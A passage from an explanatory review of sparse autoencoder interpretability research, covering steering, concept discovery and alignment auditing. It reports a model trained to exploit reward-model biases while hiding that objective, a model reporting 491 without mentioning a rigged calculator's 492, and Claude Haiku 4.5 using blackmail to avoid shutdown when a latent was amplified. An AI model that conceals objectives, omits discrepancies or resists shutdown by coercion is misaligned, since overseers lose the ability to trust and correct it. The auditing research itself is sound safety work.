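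Better labels help as well. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but worse overall than prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the part of the score that measures only whether the concept appears, which suggests that the labels were right and that most of the remaining loss was in fluency or relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in products. Their method also needs a labelled dataset, and avoiding that need is one of the main attractions of autoencoders.

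*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more interpretable autoencoders steer better. It compared SAEBench interpretability scores with AxBench steering scores for 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and L0 values from about 50 to 820. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and disappeared among the densest.

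Wang and colleagues also tried a different way of choosing latents, based on how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53% on average compared with choosing latents by Arad and colleagues' output score. Some of the gain may come from testing several groups of latents for each autoencoder and keeping the best. Among the latents chosen this way, the link between interpretability and steering vanished.

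Splitting may explain part of the difficulty. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Latents whose directions are close to a linear probe's tend to steer about equally well, so adding the latents that a concept has split into could work better than choosing latents by statistics alone.

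Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic found that even an AI model given detailed descriptions of latents struggles to predict which one will affect a model's answer. They used latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a related tool that predicts the outputs of several layers. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two latents for "green" fired, but only one changed the answer when suppressed. The other was connected to later latents for numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about green's code. They then assembled ten groups of similar latents, each containing one that affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.45 with the usual descriptions and 0.36 when also given the latents' downstream connections.

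### Finding concepts nobody had named

Probing and steering both begin with a concept that a researcher has already chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders should instead be used to discover concepts, such as what biases a model's decisions or which properties of medical records predict a patient's health. In their account, nearly all the negative results come from tasks where the concept is chosen in advance. A linear probe can't discover concepts by itself, because someone has to decide what to label.

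The critics' own studies contain evidence for this view. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks in their data without the latents, except by reading through the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar discoveries. One latent marked many sentences as ungrammatical that CoLA, a standard dataset, labels grammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. In another dataset, a punctuation latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

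A simpler method could have found both problems. Logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences in CoLA. When the researchers ran the classifier trained on the other dataset over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. However, they ran these checks after the latents had shown them what to look for, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone would have found the problems as quickly with the baseline alone. The latents already had descriptions, and an autoencoder can separate several patterns, while a probe gives only one direction to interpret.

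Marks sees another use for latents, between detecting known concepts and discovering new ones. Sometimes researchers know what a model should ignore but have no data that isolates it. In a 2024 experiment, the basis for SAEBench's test for removing spurious correlations, a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies relied on gender. Marks and colleagues looked through the latents that affected the classifier and removed those related to gender. They didn't need any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession.

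A much simpler method, deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies, also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, and is now less confident that the technique would succeed on a harder one. He still thinks the argument for the technique holds, because some unwanted behaviour isn't tied to particular words that could be deleted. For example, a model that gives its own best answer and one that says what a person wants to hear may produce identical text throughout the available data.

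### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tests discovery more directly. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors had to identify it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this.

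Sparse autoencoders helped auditors in the early versions of the game, but only under favourable conditions. AI agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. Marks, who led the original study, also reports that ordinary semantic search was a good baseline.

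Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the game with a new tool. Kantamneni had by then joined Anthropic, and Marks was a co-author. A natural language autoencoder also compresses an activation and reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a passage of text instead of a list of latents. It has two parts, both made from copies of the language model:

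1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is accurate, even if the text is unreadable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. The finished versions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

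For the game, the researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse one on the same layer, using only general text. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Adding the sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve results with any combination of tools. It had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea that connected them.

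The verbaliser had an advantage, however. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already carried traces of the invented documents, which the sparse autoencoder could learn about only through activations on general text. This advantage is realistic, since a developer auditing its own model could do the same, but it means the result doesn't show that text is a better format than latents for the same information. The choice of layer also mattered, because explanations from natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. And when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, search alone did well and the new tool added nothing.

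Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims, a problem that sparse autoencoders mostly avoid. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. The method also takes a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description requires generating hundreds of tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes its latents with one matrix multiplication.

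Because of these differences, sparse latents are still useful for checking the natural language autoencoder's descriptions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated a case where the model used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the influence of individual latents. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the calculator ran, and they influenced the final answer more than the latents for the calculator's result did.

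Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe another use in auditing. Several latents related to desperation looked alike, but only one had downstream connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation rather than discussing it. When they amplified that latent in a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 used blackmail to avoid being shut down, which it normally refuses to do. Amplifying the others did not have this effect. Both cases show that latents can contribute to an audit, but neither includes a comparison with a simpler method, so they don't show that an audit needs latents.

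### What the two sides still dispute

By spring 2025, the two sides agreed on more than the negative results might suggest. In the discussion of DeepMind's decision, one participant compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which find rough groupings in data without revealing its true structure. Marks agreed and said he had always used sparse autoencoders this way. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. But he doubted that such an inventory would be much more valuable than an approximate one, because he thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough form of it should be useful already.

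They disagreed about where that use lies. Members of the DeepMind team saw the most promise in generating hypotheses, but questioned whether autoencoders do this better than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He expected most of it to come from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. Another participant doubted this would happen often, because researchers willing to put that much effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead.
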